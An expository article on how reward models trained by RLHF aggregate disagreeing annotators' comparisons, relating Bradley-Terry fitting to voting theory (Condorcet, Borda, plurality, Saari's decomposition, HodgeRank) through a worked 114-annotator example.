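# Voting paradoxes in reward models trained on the comparisons of disagreeing annotators

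## How disagreeing annotators become one reward score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, mostly language models, on people's judgements of their output. It suits qualities that people recognise more easily than they can define, such as tact or readability. The method relies on a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single score for how good the response is. Annotators, usually paid contractors, compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Training then adjusts the network until its scores fit their picks as closely as possible.

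A reward model gives each response a single score, even when annotators disagree about which response is better. Fitting that score to their conflicting choices settles the disagreement, much as an election does. Theorists of social choice, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, have known since the eighteenth century that sensible voting rules can pick different winners from the same ballots. In machine learning, the rule tends to be chosen by default. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe loss functions, the formulas that training minimises, as implicit rules for combining preferences that are often used without explicit scrutiny of the values they favour.

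### From picks to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the standard RLHF recipe into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they have the language model write responses, score each one with the reward model, and use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers now combine RLHF with other late-stage training, such as reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, but RLHF is still the main method for training style and preferences that are hard to quantify.

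*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic case, OpenAI's InstructGPT. The team hired about 40 contractors and gathered a reward-model dataset of 33,000 prompts. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine responses, which gave between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons. To build the reward model, the team removed the final layer of a language model, which turns its internal state into words, and trained the model to output a single number instead.

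The Bradley-Terry model connects the picks to the numbers. Give response $i$ a score $r_i$. The probability that an annotator prefers $i$ to $j$ is then

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}.$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference, written $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$. Equal scores mean an even chance of winning the comparison, a one-point lead means a 73% chance, and a two-point lead means 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023), Zermelo had the formula in 1928, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952.

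Training looks for the scores that make the recorded picks most probable. For a comparison in which the annotator chose response $c$ and rejected response $d$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma(r_c - r_d) = \log\left(1 + e^{-(r_c - r_d)}\right).$$

The loss is about 0.13 if the chosen response scores two points higher than the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores two points lower. In the second case, training pushes the two scores hard towards the annotator's order. The Bradley-Terry rewards are the scores that minimise the total loss over all comparisons.

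Each annotator's pick adds a term to this sum, even when the picks conflict. Suppose 114 annotators compare responses A and B, and 58 prefer A while 56 prefer B. Let $x = r_A - r_B$ be A's lead. The total loss is $58\log(1+e^{-x}) + 56\log(1+e^{x})$, and setting its derivative to zero gives $\sigma(x) = 58/114$. A therefore leads by $\log(58/56)$, about 0.035 points. The lead is this small because 56 annotators preferred B, but nothing in the result identifies them as a group.

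A lead that small can still matter once the language model is trained on the reward scores. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual training objective, which rewards high scores and penalises drift from the original model. Its ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each response by $e^{\beta r}$, where a larger $\beta$ means stronger optimisation. With $\beta = 50$, a lead of 0.035 makes A nearly six times as likely relative to B as it was before, even though the annotators were almost evenly split.

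### What the formula takes for granted

One way to derive the Bradley-Terry formula is to assume that every response has a true quality, the same for everyone. Each annotator perceives that quality with a random error and picks the response that seems better. If the errors are independent and follow an extreme-value (Gumbel) distribution, the logistic formula above gives the exact probability of each pick. Under these assumptions, annotators are interchangeable, and when two of them disagree, at least one has misperceived the responses' quality. Adding more annotators would average out these errors.

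This is a fair description of an annotator who skims a long answer and misses a mistake, but a poor one of two people who want different things. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects annotators' choices but isn't an input to the reward model. The most obvious case is the annotator's identity. Their example is a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Its developers ask users whether they like seeing information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from high-income families and prefer other content, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. This slightly benefits the majority but greatly harms the students who needed the information.

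If 80% of users pick the other content and 20% pick the grant, the fitted gap is $\log 4$, or about 1.4 points against the grant. The gap would be the same if every user mildly disliked grant information and picked it by mistake one time in five. Averaging over more users makes the estimate more precise in both cases, but only in the second does it measure an opinion the users share.

Ouyang and colleagues' contractors were screened partly for agreement with the researchers and worked from detailed instructions, yet any two of them agreed only about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on their choices predicted those same contractors' preferences with 72.4% accuracy, roughly as well as one contractor predicts another. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model to the preferences of a particular group of labelers and to their own, since they had written the instructions.

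More recent figures come from MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged every item. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that the two experts gave different labels 50.1% of the time. On the 2,885 items where the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowdworkers, the two pairs chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. The 9.2% alone does not refute the noise account, because with only two people in each group, random error would also produce some of these opposite choices.

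Another of Jha's measurements is harder to reconcile with the view that disagreement is error around a shared quality scale. On that view, disagreement should shrink as the difference in quality grows, since a big difference is hard to misread. Jha sorted the comparisons by the quality gap between the two language models that wrote the responses and found no such drop. Expert and crowd majorities differed on 48.1% of the most closely matched items and on 51.4% of the most widely separated ones. This evidence is only suggestive, because the gap is between whole models rather than the two responses being compared, and the overall rate of disagreement depends on the rule for breaking ties inside each pool.

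If annotators disagree partly about values, the fitted score no longer estimates something they share. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats it as a summary that depends on which pairs the developers sampled, how they modelled the labels and which loss they minimised. Changing any of these can produce a different score from the same annotators. Voting outcomes likewise depend on both the ballots and the rule for counting them.

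### One set of annotators, three winners

Now suppose that each of the 114 annotators has a complete ranking of three responses to the same prompt, A, B and C. A profile lists how many annotators hold each possible ranking. *Explaining All Three-Alternative Voting Outcomes* (Saari, 1999) uses this profile to show how much the results of reasonable voting rules can differ.

| Annotators | Best | Middle | Worst |
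|---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| 33 | A | B | C |
| 0 | A | C | B |
| 25 | C | A | B |
| 17 | C | B | A |
| 14 | B | C | A |
| 25 | B | A | C |

Plurality, the rule used in most familiar elections, counts only first choices. C has 25 + 17 = 42 first choices, B has 14 + 25 = 39, and A has 33. C wins, although a majority of the annotators, 58 of 114, rank it last.

In the 1780s, the Marquis de Condorcet proposed comparing candidates two at a time. Here, 58 annotators (33 + 25) rank A above B and 56 rank B above A. A also beats C by 58 to 56, and B beats C by 72 to 42. A is therefore the Condorcet winner, the response that beats every other response by majority in direct comparison. Its majority margin (the votes for it minus the votes against) is only 2 against each rival, while B's margin over C is 30.

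Jean-Charles de Borda, Condorcet's contemporary, wanted the size of the victories to count. Under the Borda count, each annotator gives two points to the best of three responses, one to the middle one and none to the worst. B wins with 2 × 39 + 50 = 128 points, ahead of A with 2 × 33 + 50 = 116 and C with 2 × 42 + 14 = 98.

The Borda totals can also be computed from the pairwise counts alone. Each annotator gives a response one point for every other response they rank below it, so their top choice gets two points and their middle choice gets one. A's total is therefore 58 + 58, B's is 56 + 72, and C's is 56 + 42. Win shares, the fractions of annotators who prefer one response to another, are often easier to work with. A response's Borda score is its average win share against its rivals, which is 50.9% for A, 56.1% for B and 43.0% for C.

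| Response | First choices | Direct comparisons | Borda total |
|:---:|:---:|:---|:---:|
| A | 33 | beats B 58–56, beats C 58–56 | 116 |
| B | 39 | loses to A 56–58, beats C 72–42 | 128 |
| C | 42 | loses to A 56–58, loses to B 42–72 | 98 |

Each of the three responses has some claim to being the annotators' choice. The plurality winner's claim is the easiest to dismiss, because plurality ignores everything below the top of each ranking. Choosing between Condorcet and Borda is harder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* treats the question as unsettled, and Saari favors Borda. The case for A, the Condorcet winner, is that a majority prefers it to each alternative. Supporters of Borda can reply that B falls only two votes short of beating A and beats C easily, while A wins both of its comparisons narrowly.

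A cannot win under a different choice of points either. Suppose first place earns one point, last place earns nothing and the middle place earns $s$ points, where $s$ lies between 0 and 1. Saari gives the totals as $33 + 50s$ for A, $39 + 50s$ for B and $42 + 14s$ for C. A is six points behind B whatever $s$ is. C wins when $s$ is below 1/12, and B wins for every larger value.

These annotators' majority preferences form a ranking, A over B over C, but majority preferences don't always form one. With three annotators, one might rank A over B over C, another B over C over A, and the third C over A over B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each annotator is consistent, but the group's preferences form a majority cycle, so there is no Condorcet winner. A single score per response cannot reproduce this cycle, because if A scores higher than B and B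 scores higher than C, A must also score higher than C.

### How training differs from an election

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, point out that voting theory usually starts with a fixed list of candidates and a full ranking from each voter, and ends with a winner or a short list of winners. An annotator for a reward model sees only a small sample from an unlimited set of possible responses, with no guarantee about which annotators judge which responses. The resulting scoring function has to work on text nobody has judged. Halpern and colleagues add that the scores must carry over to new prompts and to people who never took part in the labelling.

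To limit costs, InstructGPT collected only one contractor's label for most comparisons, so those pairs had no vote count such as 58 to 56. The dataset would instead hold one annotator's choice on one prompt and a different annotator's choice on a similar prompt. Their conflicting preferences are combined only because the network uses the same parameters to score both prompts. The 36 comparisons produced by one contractor's ranking of nine responses also reflect only one person's preferences.

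In a simpler setting, all 114 annotators compare all three pairs, giving 342 picks, and the network can assign any scores to A, B and C. This isolates the part of the process that resembles voting. When the logistic loss is minimised, which scores highest: A (the Condorcet winner), B (the Borda winner) or C (the plurality winner)?

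## Splitting a set of rankings into agreeing and conflicting parts

Plurality, majority comparison and the Borda count pick three different winners from the same 114 annotators' rankings because each rule depends on different features of the profile. For three alternatives, Saari separates those features by treating the profile as a vector, a list of numbers, and writing it as the sum of four simpler vectors: a Kernel part that produces only ties, a Basic part on which all the usual rules agree, a Condorcet part that changes only the majority comparisons, and a Reversal part that changes only the results of rules such as plurality.

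### The four parts

Three responses can be ranked in six ways. ABC means "A over B over C". Saari lists the rankings in the order ABC, ACB, CAB, CBA, BCA, BAC, which makes the running example the vector (33, 0, 25, 17, 14, 25). The following vectors generate the four parts.

| Vector | ABC | ACB | CAB | CBA | BCA | BAC |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Kernel | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Basic, for A | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
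| Basic, for B | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Basic, for C | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Condorcet | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Reversal, for A | 1 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Reversal, for B | −2 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Reversal, for C | 1 | −2 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 1 |

The Kernel vector has one annotator for each ranking. The Basic vector for A adds an annotator to each ranking that has A first and removes one from each ranking that has A last. The Condorcet vector adds an annotator to ABC, CAB and BCA, which together form a majority cycle, and removes one from each of the other three rankings, which form the opposite cycle. The Reversal vector for C adds an annotator to each ranking that has C first or last and removes two from each ranking that has C in the middle. The Basic, Condorcet and Reversal vectors can have negative entries because they describe shifts away from an even split, and a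 large enough Kernel part keeps every total at zero or above.

The three Basic vectors add up to zero, and so do the three Reversal vectors, so two of each are enough. That leaves 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 6 independent directions, as many as a profile has entries. Vectors from different parts are also orthogonal, meaning that the products of their matching entries add up to zero. Every profile therefore splits into the four parts in exactly one way.

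Saari's theorem about this split covers pairwise votes and all positional rules. The positional rules differ only in $s$, the number of points they give for a middle place. The Kernel part produces a complete tie under pairwise votes and under every positional rule.

In the Basic part, each response gains as many middle places as it loses, so the value of $s$ makes no difference and all positional rules give the same tallies. The majorities rank the responses in the same order as the tallies. If the Basic part is $a$ times A's vector plus $b$ times B's plus $c$ times C's, then A's margin over B is $4(a-b)$, B's over C is $4(b-c)$ and A's over C is $4(a-c)$. Each response has a single score and the margins are differences between these scores, so A's margin over B plus B's over C equals A's over C. Saari calls this additive transitivity. It is a stronger condition than the majorities forming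 a ranking, because it fixes the size of the third margin as well as its direction.

Each copy of the Condorcet vector raises A's margin over B, B's over C, and C's over A by two votes each. Positional tallies don't change, because each response gains first, second, and third places as often as it loses them.

The Reversal part has the opposite effect. It gives each ranking the same entry as its reverse, so an annotator who ranks ABC cancels one who ranks CBA in all three direct comparisons, but their points do not cancel under most positional rules. One copy of C's Reversal vector gives C an extra $2(1-2s)$ points and takes $1-2s$ from each of A and B. These changes vanish only when $s = 1/2$, the Borda count.

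Saari illustrates this with 16 voters: five rank ACB, five BCA, three ABC and three CBA. Every direct comparison is an 8 to 8 tie, yet A wins the plurality vote with 8 first choices to B's 5 and C's 3. If all 16 voters reversed their rankings, the profile would be unchanged and A would win again.

One can dispute whether opposite rankings should cancel. *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins* (2025) formalizes the principle as Saari's axiom of Neutral Reversal, under which adding two voters with exactly opposite rankings leaves the outcome unchanged. Saari points out that anyone who rejects the axiom must decide what one ABC voter and one CBA voter should produce together. Plurality puts A and C ahead of B, while a rule with $s$ above 1/2 puts B, the compromise, ahead of both. This dispute doesn't arise with pairwise data, because the two voters' picks cancel on every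 pair.

### The 114 annotators taken apart

We can split the running example by pairing each ranking with its opposite. ABC has 33 annotators and CBA has 17, ACB has none and BCA has 14, and CAB and BAC have 25 each. Opposite rankings have equal entries in the Kernel and Reversal parts, and entries that differ only in sign in the Basic and Condorcet parts. Averaging each pair therefore gives Kernel plus Reversal, and halving each difference gives Basic plus Condorcet.

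The averages are 25, 7 and 25. Their mean is 19, which is the Kernel coefficient (114 annotators divided by six rankings). Subtracting 19 from each average leaves 6, −12 and 6, which is six times the Reversal vector for C.

The halved differences give the vector (8, −7, 0, −8, 7, 0). Each Basic vector sums to zero over ABC, CAB and BCA, so the average of those three entries, (8 + 0 + 7)/3 = 5, is the Condorcet coefficient. Subtracting five times the Condorcet vector leaves (3, −2, −5, −3, 2, 5), which is three times A's Basic vector plus five times B's.

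| Ranking | Annotators | Kernel | Basic | Condorcet | Reversal |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ABC | 33 | 19 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| ACB | 0 | 19 | −2 | −5 | −12 |
| CAB | 25 | 19 | −5 | 5 | 6 |
| CBA | 17 | 19 | −3 | −5 | 6 |
| BCA | 14 | 19 | 2 | 5 | −12 |
| BAC | 25 | 19 | 5 | −5 | 6 |

Since pairwise and positional tallies are sums over annotators, one can tally each part separately and add the results.

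| Part | Margins A–B, B–C, C–A | First choices A, B, C | Borda points A, B, C |
|:---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Kernel | 0, 0, 0 | 38, 38, 38 | 114, 114, 114 |
| Basic | −8, 20, −12 | 1, 7, −8 | 2, 14, −16 |
| Condorcet | 10, 10, 10 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Reversal | 0, 0, 0 | −6, −6, 12 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Total | 2, 30, −2 | 33, 39, 42 | 116, 128, 98 |

On the Basic part alone, every rule ranks B over A over C. Adding the Condorcet part, which has a coefficient of 5, makes A the majority winner. It turns A's deficit of 8 votes against B into a lead of 2, and cuts A's lead over C from 12 to 2. A coefficient of $c$ adds $2c$ to the margins of A over B, B over C, and C over A, so A beats both rivals only if $c$ is between 4 and 6. With a coefficient between −10 and 4, B would beat both rivals. Above 6, the majorities would form a cycle.

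The Reversal part makes C the plurality winner by giving it 12 more first choices and taking 6 each from A and B. C wins only if the Reversal coefficient exceeds 5, and here it is 6. The Kernel and Condorcet parts do not contribute to C's victory.

The Condorcet and Reversal parts affect different rules, so their effects can be combined freely. Saari proves that for any positional rule except Borda, any ranking of the three alternatives, and any result for each of the three pairs, some profile produces that ranking and those pairwise results together. The proof builds the profile by starting with a Basic part, adding a Condorcet part to change the majorities, and adding a Reversal part to change the positional ranking. In one of his constructions, the profile (0, 15, 12, 6, 9, 12), the Borda order is C, A, B and the plurality order is B, C, A, while head to head A ties with both rivals and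 C beats B.

Orthogonality also lets us compare the sizes of the parts. The squared entries sum to 76 for the Basic part, 150 for the Condorcet part and 432 for the Reversal part. The Basic part thus makes up less than 12% of the example's departure from an even split, and the Reversal part nearly two thirds. Pairwise comparisons do not capture the Reversal part, so different populations can produce identical comparison data. In this example, C can win only because of the Reversal part. Without that part, C comes last under every positional rule, and it loses both of its direct comparisons either way.

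### The cube and the transitivity plane

Saari pictures the remaining conflict, between A and B, by dividing the A–B, B–C and C–A margins by the number of voters and plotting them as a point in space. Each coordinate runs from −1 to 1, so every outcome lies inside a cube. If all annotators rank ABC, the point is the corner (1, 1, −1). Six of the eight corners correspond to unanimous votes like this one. The other two, (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, −1), would require annotators who each prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or the reverse. A consistent annotator's coordinates add up to 1 or −1, so the coordinates of any average add up to a number from −1 to 1, which rules out the two cyclic corners and the parts of the cube near them.

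The line between the two missing corners is the cyclic axis. The transitivity plane passes through the centre of the cube at right angles to this axis and contains the points whose three coordinates add up to zero. On this plane, each alternative can be given a single score so that every margin is the difference between two scores. Any outcome is a point on the plane plus a move parallel to the axis. The point is the transitive component of the margins, which comes from the Basic part of the profile, and the move is the cyclic component, which comes from the Condorcet part.

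Whole votes are easier to follow than fractions. The example's margins are 2, 30 and −2, with an average of 10. Subtracting that average from each margin gives the split

$$(2,\ 30,\ -2) = (-8,\ 20,\ -12) + (10,\ 10,\ 10).$$

The Borda count depends only on the transitive component, because in the cyclic component each response wins one comparison and loses another by the same amount, which adds zero to its total. The transitive component can therefore be recovered from the totals. Summing each response's margins against its rivals gives 2 + 2 = 4 for A, −2 + 30 = 28 for B and −30 − 2 = −32 for C. Dividing by three gives scores of 4/3, 28/3 and −32/3. The differences between these scores are exactly the transitive margins, which are −8 for A over B, 20 for B over C and −12 for C over A.

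Borda also gives the point on the plane nearest to the actual outcome. Saari compares finding this point to inflating a balloon around the outcome until it touches the plane. In the example, the squared distance is 3 × 10² = 300. If the scores had to put A level with B, the closest margins they could produce would be (0, 16, −16), at a squared distance of 4 + 196 + 196 = 396. Scores that put A strictly ahead of B fit even worse. So although A wins both of its comparisons, the scores that best match all three margins put B first.

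This can happen because the plane lies at an angle to the regions of the cube that correspond to rankings. The sign pattern (+, +, −) means A over B over C, and the example's outcome lies just inside that region. Moving the point to the plane, parallel to the cyclic axis, changes the sign of the A–B margin and puts the point in the region for B over A over C.

There are limits to how much the majority and Borda orders can differ. A Condorcet winner has a positive margin against every rival, so its total is positive. All the totals add up to zero, so it cannot come last in the Borda order. A response that loses every comparison has a negative total and must finish below the Condorcet winner. Conversely, Saari also proves that if the majorities form a ranking, the Borda winner is above the Borda loser in that ranking. Other positional rules do not guarantee this.

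Reward-model training measures fit by logistic loss, not squared distance, so the picture alone does not show where the Bradley-Terry rewards fall.

A cyclic component also doesn't require cyclic preferences, or even disagreement. If every annotator ranks ABC, the margins are (1, 1, −1), which average 1/3. The transitive component is (2/3, 2/3, −4/3), in which A leads C by twice as much as it leads B. Real margins cannot exceed 1, and adding the cyclic component (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) lowers A's lead over C from 4/3 to 1 and raises the other two leads from 2/3 to 1. Saari takes this as one sign that the cyclic part distorts the vote and ought to cancel.

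### The same split from symmetry alone

Daugherty, Eustis and colleagues (2007) reach these results in *Voting, the Symmetric Group, and Representation Theory* by studying the effect of renaming the alternatives. The symmetric group is the set of all ways to reassign the names. Positional rules are neutral, meaning that swapping A and B in every ranking swaps their tallies and changes nothing else. Representation theory splits the space of profiles into the smallest subspaces that every renaming maps back into themselves. With three alternatives, these subspaces have dimensions 1, 2, 2 and 1, the same as Saari's four parts. *Representation Theory of the Symmetric Group in Voting Theory and Game Theory* (2015) notes that many of Saari's subspaces are of this kind.

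No positional rule can respond to the Condorcet part. Renaming A as B, B as C and C as A leaves the Condorcet vector unchanged, because ABC, BCA and CAB swap among themselves, as do the other three rankings. Under a neutral rule, the three tallies must therefore be equal. The vector adds as many annotators as it removes, so the tallies also sum to zero, and each of them must be zero. More generally, Schur's lemma implies that a neutral rule that adds up votes either reduces one of the smallest pieces to zero or carries it over intact to a piece of the same type. The possible tallies contain no piece of the Condorcet type, so the rule must reduce the Condorcet part to zero.

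Turning every ranking upside down separates the Basic part from the Reversal part, because it changes the sign of the Basic part and leaves the Reversal part unchanged. Exchanging names alone does not separate them, because the two parts, both two-dimensional, behave identically under it.

Daugherty and colleagues prove that, for any number of alternatives, the only positional rules one can compute from pairwise tallies alone are the Borda count and its mirror image, which ranks the Borda loser first. This is the paper's most useful result for a dataset of comparisons. Being computable from pairwise tallies is a stronger property than cancelling opposite rankings. With four alternatives, for example, a rule that awards 6, 5, 1 and 0 points also treats opposite ballots as a tie, because first and last place together earn as much as second and third. But it can give different results for two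 electorates with identical pairwise tallies.

### More than three responses

With $n$ responses there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, each with its own margin. *Connecting Arrow's Theorem, Voting Theory, and the Traveling Salesperson Problem* (Saari, 2022) extends the split of the margins to any $n$. The transitive component has $n-1$ dimensions, because it depends only on the differences between $n$ scores. The cyclic component has the remaining $(n-1)(n-2)/2$ dimensions.

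| Responses | Pairs | Transitive dimensions | Cyclic dimensions |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| 10 | 45 | 9 | 36 |

Cycles of three are enough to build the whole cyclic component. For example, the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A is the sum of the cycle A, B, C and the cycle A, C, D. The first includes a win for C over A and the second an equal win for A over C, so these two wins cancel.

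The formula for the scores also carries over. If $m_{ij}$ is the margin of response $i$ over response $j$, the score of $i$ is

$$s_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \neq i} m_{ij},$$

and the transitive component of each margin is $s_i - s_j$. As Saari shows, these scores give the Borda ranking, and they remain the nearest point in the transitive subspace, which now has more dimensions than a plane.

With ten responses, 36 of the 45 dimensions are cyclic. This counts the ways the margins could deviate from single scores, but the size of the deviation depends on the annotators and need not be four-fifths of the total. If they all agree on one ranking, every margin is 1 in favour of the higher response, so the 45 squared margins add up to 45. The formula gives transitive margins of 1/5 between neighbours in the ranking, 2/5 between responses two places apart, and so on, and their squares add up to 33.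 The cyclic component accounts for the remaining 12, or 27% of the total, entirely because margins are capped at 1.

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, developed a closely related split for messier data. Their method, HodgeRank, treats alternatives as points in a network and draws a link between two alternatives if someone has compared them. It chooses the scores that minimise

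$$\sum w_{ij}\,\bigl(m_{ij} - (s_i - s_j)\bigr)^2,$$

where $m_{ij}$ is now the average margin on a link and $w_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons behind it. When every pair has the same number of comparisons, the result is the Borda ranking. The method also works when many pairs have none, the normal situation in preference datasets for language models.

When annotators leave some pairs of responses uncompared, their preferences can form a cycle that a check for three-way cycles would miss. Suppose they compare six responses only in a ring, and each response beats the next. The whole ring is a cycle, but no three responses have all been compared with one another. Jiang and colleagues therefore divide the cyclic component into a curl part, built from three-way cycles, and a harmonic part, for longer cycles that cannot be made by combining three-way cycles. The harmonic part is zero when every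 pair has been compared.

Jiang and colleagues use the size of the cyclic component to judge how reliable the ranking is. Their cyclicity ratio is the squared size of the cyclic component divided by the squared size of all the margins together. For the 114 annotators it is 300/908, or 0.33. They computed it for six films from the Netflix prize dataset, comparing ratings that the same customer gave in the same month, and got 0.30. With six films, 10 of the 15 dimensions are cyclic, so margins pointing in a random direction would give about 0.67 on average, more than twice the observed ratio. Most of the inconsistency involved one pair, *Witness* and *October Sky*. Two three-way cycles affected that pair by more than three times the gap between the films' scores, and no other pair had a cyclic effect larger than its score gap. The order of those two films was therefore unreliable, even if the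 rest of the ranking was sound. These results are weak evidence about annotators who compare chatbot answers, because they come from only six films rated before 2006.

The split also depends on the scale of the comparisons. Saari uses margins. Jiang and colleagues allow several scales, including the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of votes for to votes against. If annotators choose exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, with rewards of 4, 2 and 0 for A, B and C, the log-odds are 2 for A over B, 2 for B over C and 4 for A over C. The first two add up to the third, so the log-odds have no cyclic component. The margins are 0.76, 0.76 and 0.96, and they do have a cyclic component because the first two add up to far more than the third. A cyclic component is therefore evidence against the Bradley-Terry model if it appears in the log-odds and is too large to be sampling error,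 but not if it appears only in the margins.

For the 114 annotators, the log-odds for A–B, B–C and C–A are 0.035, 0.539 and −0.035. They do not add up to zero, so no set of Bradley-Terry rewards can reproduce all three win shares. Subtracting their average leaves a transitive component of (−0.145, 0.359, −0.215), in which the order is again B, A, C. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds a preference model on the log-odds scale, with a single score for the transitive component and a separate vector for the cyclic one.

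## Why a Bradley-Terry reward ranks responses by Borda score

If the 114 annotators compare all three pairs of responses, Bradley-Terry training gives the highest reward to B, the Borda winner, although majorities prefer A to each of its rivals. This follows from a general theorem that, under four conditions, Bradley-Terry rewards rank responses by Borda score, whether or not the Bradley-Terry formula describes how the annotators choose.

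### The theorem and its proof

Halpern and colleagues state the theorem for the responses to a single prompt. The conditions are:

- Training can give each response any score, independently of the others.
- Training uses the exact win shares, as it would with unlimited comparisons.
- The two responses in each comparison are independent draws from one distribution.
- The loss reaches its minimum at finite scores.

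The Borda score of a response is then its average win share against a response drawn from that distribution, counting a comparison with itself as half a win. If every response is equally likely to be drawn, this ranks the responses in the same order as averaging over only the other responses.

For the proof, let $p_{ij}$ be the share of annotators who prefer response $i$ to response $j$, and let $d_j$ be the probability of drawing $j$. Start with one pair. If $x = r_i - r_j$, the pair contributes

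$$-p_{ij}\log\sigma(x) - (1-p_{ij})\log\sigma(-x)$$

to the loss, weighted by how often it comes up. The derivative with respect to $x$ is $\sigma(x) - p_{ij}$, the predicted win share minus the actual one. Each pair therefore pushes $r_i$ up when the model underestimates $i$ and down when it overestimates $i$.

At the minimum, these pushes must balance for every response. Adding them up over all of $i$'s opponents gives the first-order condition

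$$\sum_j d_j\,\sigma(r_i - r_j) = \sum_j d_j\,p_{ij}.$$

The right-hand side is $i$'s Borda score, and the left-hand side is $f(r_i)$, where $f(t) = \sum_j d_j\,\sigma(t - r_j)$. Since $\sigma$ is increasing, so is $f$, and a response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward.

The third condition matters because the last step requires the same function $f$ for every response. If some responses were compared with weaker opponents than others, each response would have its own $f$, and a high average win share might only reflect weak opponents.

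The fourth condition rules out cases such as a response that every annotator prefers to all the others. No finite score gap gives such a response a predicted win share of 100%, so training can always lower the loss by widening the gap. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* quotes Ford's 1957 condition for finite scores, which is that however the items are divided into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten an item in the other at least once. The 114 annotators' comparisons meet this condition, since even the most lopsided one is 72 to 42.

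Siththaranjan and colleagues add a penalty, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i r_i^2$, to guarantee a single finite minimum. The penalty adds $\lambda r_i$ to the left-hand side of the first-order condition. That side still rises with $r_i$, so the penalty shrinks the scores but preserves their Borda order.

They also compared learned rewards with Borda scores in a simulation where both should differ sharply from average utility. The alternatives were numbers $a$ between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, everyone valued an alternative at $a$. From 0.8 upwards, half the population valued it at $2a$ and the other half at 0. Average utility is therefore $a$ throughout, but the Borda score falls from about 0.9 just below the threshold to 0.45 just above it, because the half that values these alternatives at 0 ranks them at the bottom. The learned rewards followed the Borda scores closely and departed from average utility.

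### From chess tournaments to reward models

Borda himself proved algebraically that scoring by rank points is equivalent to counting pairwise votes, according to the Mathematical Association of America.

The other half of the theorem comes from statistics. Zermelo wanted to rate chess players, including those in unfinished tournaments, and his work contains the balance condition above, that a player's expected number of wins under the fitted scores equals the actual number. According to Halpern and colleagues, Bradley and Terry found the same condition independently, as did Ford in 1957, and Daniels and Jech later restated it. All of them assumed that the Bradley-Terry model generated the results. Under that assumption, the scores estimate real strengths, and their agreement with a voting rule is a side effect.

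Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009) stated the result in nearly its present form in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking*. Siththaranjan and colleagues later stated it for reward models, with hidden context, such as an annotator's identity, in place of the voters. They credit Rajkumar and Agarwal (2014) with similar earlier results. Their new contribution was the observation that RLHF developers were running a Borda election among their annotators, usually without intending to.

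### Fitting the 114 annotators

In the running example, every pair gets 114 votes, and the first-order condition says that predicted wins must equal actual wins:

$$
\begin{aligned}
114\,[\sigma(r_A - r_B) + \sigma(r_A - r_C)] &= 116,\\
114\,[\sigma(r_B - r_A) + \sigma(r_B - r_C)] &= 128,\\
114\,[\sigma(r_C - r_A) + \sigma(r_C - r_B)] &= 98.
\end{aligned}
$$

The numbers on the right are the Borda totals, which carry the same information as the summed margins 4, 28 and −32. *An axiomatic characterization of the Borda mean rule* gives the conversion, which here is to halve each sum and add 114. Because only score differences matter, we can require the three scores to add up to zero.

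Zermelo's own method solves these equations. Write each response's strength as $\pi_i = e^{r_i}$, start with every strength at 1, and repeatedly replace it with

$$\pi_i \leftarrow \frac{\text{wins of } i}{\sum_{j \ne i} 114/(\pi_i + \pi_j)}.$$

In the first round every denominator is 114, so the new strengths are 1.018 for A, 1.123 for B and 0.860 for C, exactly proportional to the Borda totals. Later rounds widen the gaps but keep the order, and after four rounds the scores are within 0.001 of their final values. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) notes that the method always converges but can be slow on larger problems. Reward-model developers use gradient descent instead. Both methods have the same minimum when each response's score can vary independently.

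The fitted rewards are 0.024 for A, 0.165 for B and −0.189 for C. B leads A by 0.141 points.

| Comparison | Actual votes | Predicted votes | Difference |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|
| A over B | 58 | 52.98 | +5.02 |
| B over C | 72 | 66.98 | +5.02 |
| C over A | 56 | 50.98 | +5.02 |

The model predicts that B would beat A by about 61 to 53, but A beat B by 58 to 56. It picks the wrong winner because its predicted win totals have to match the actual totals, and B has 12 more wins than A overall.

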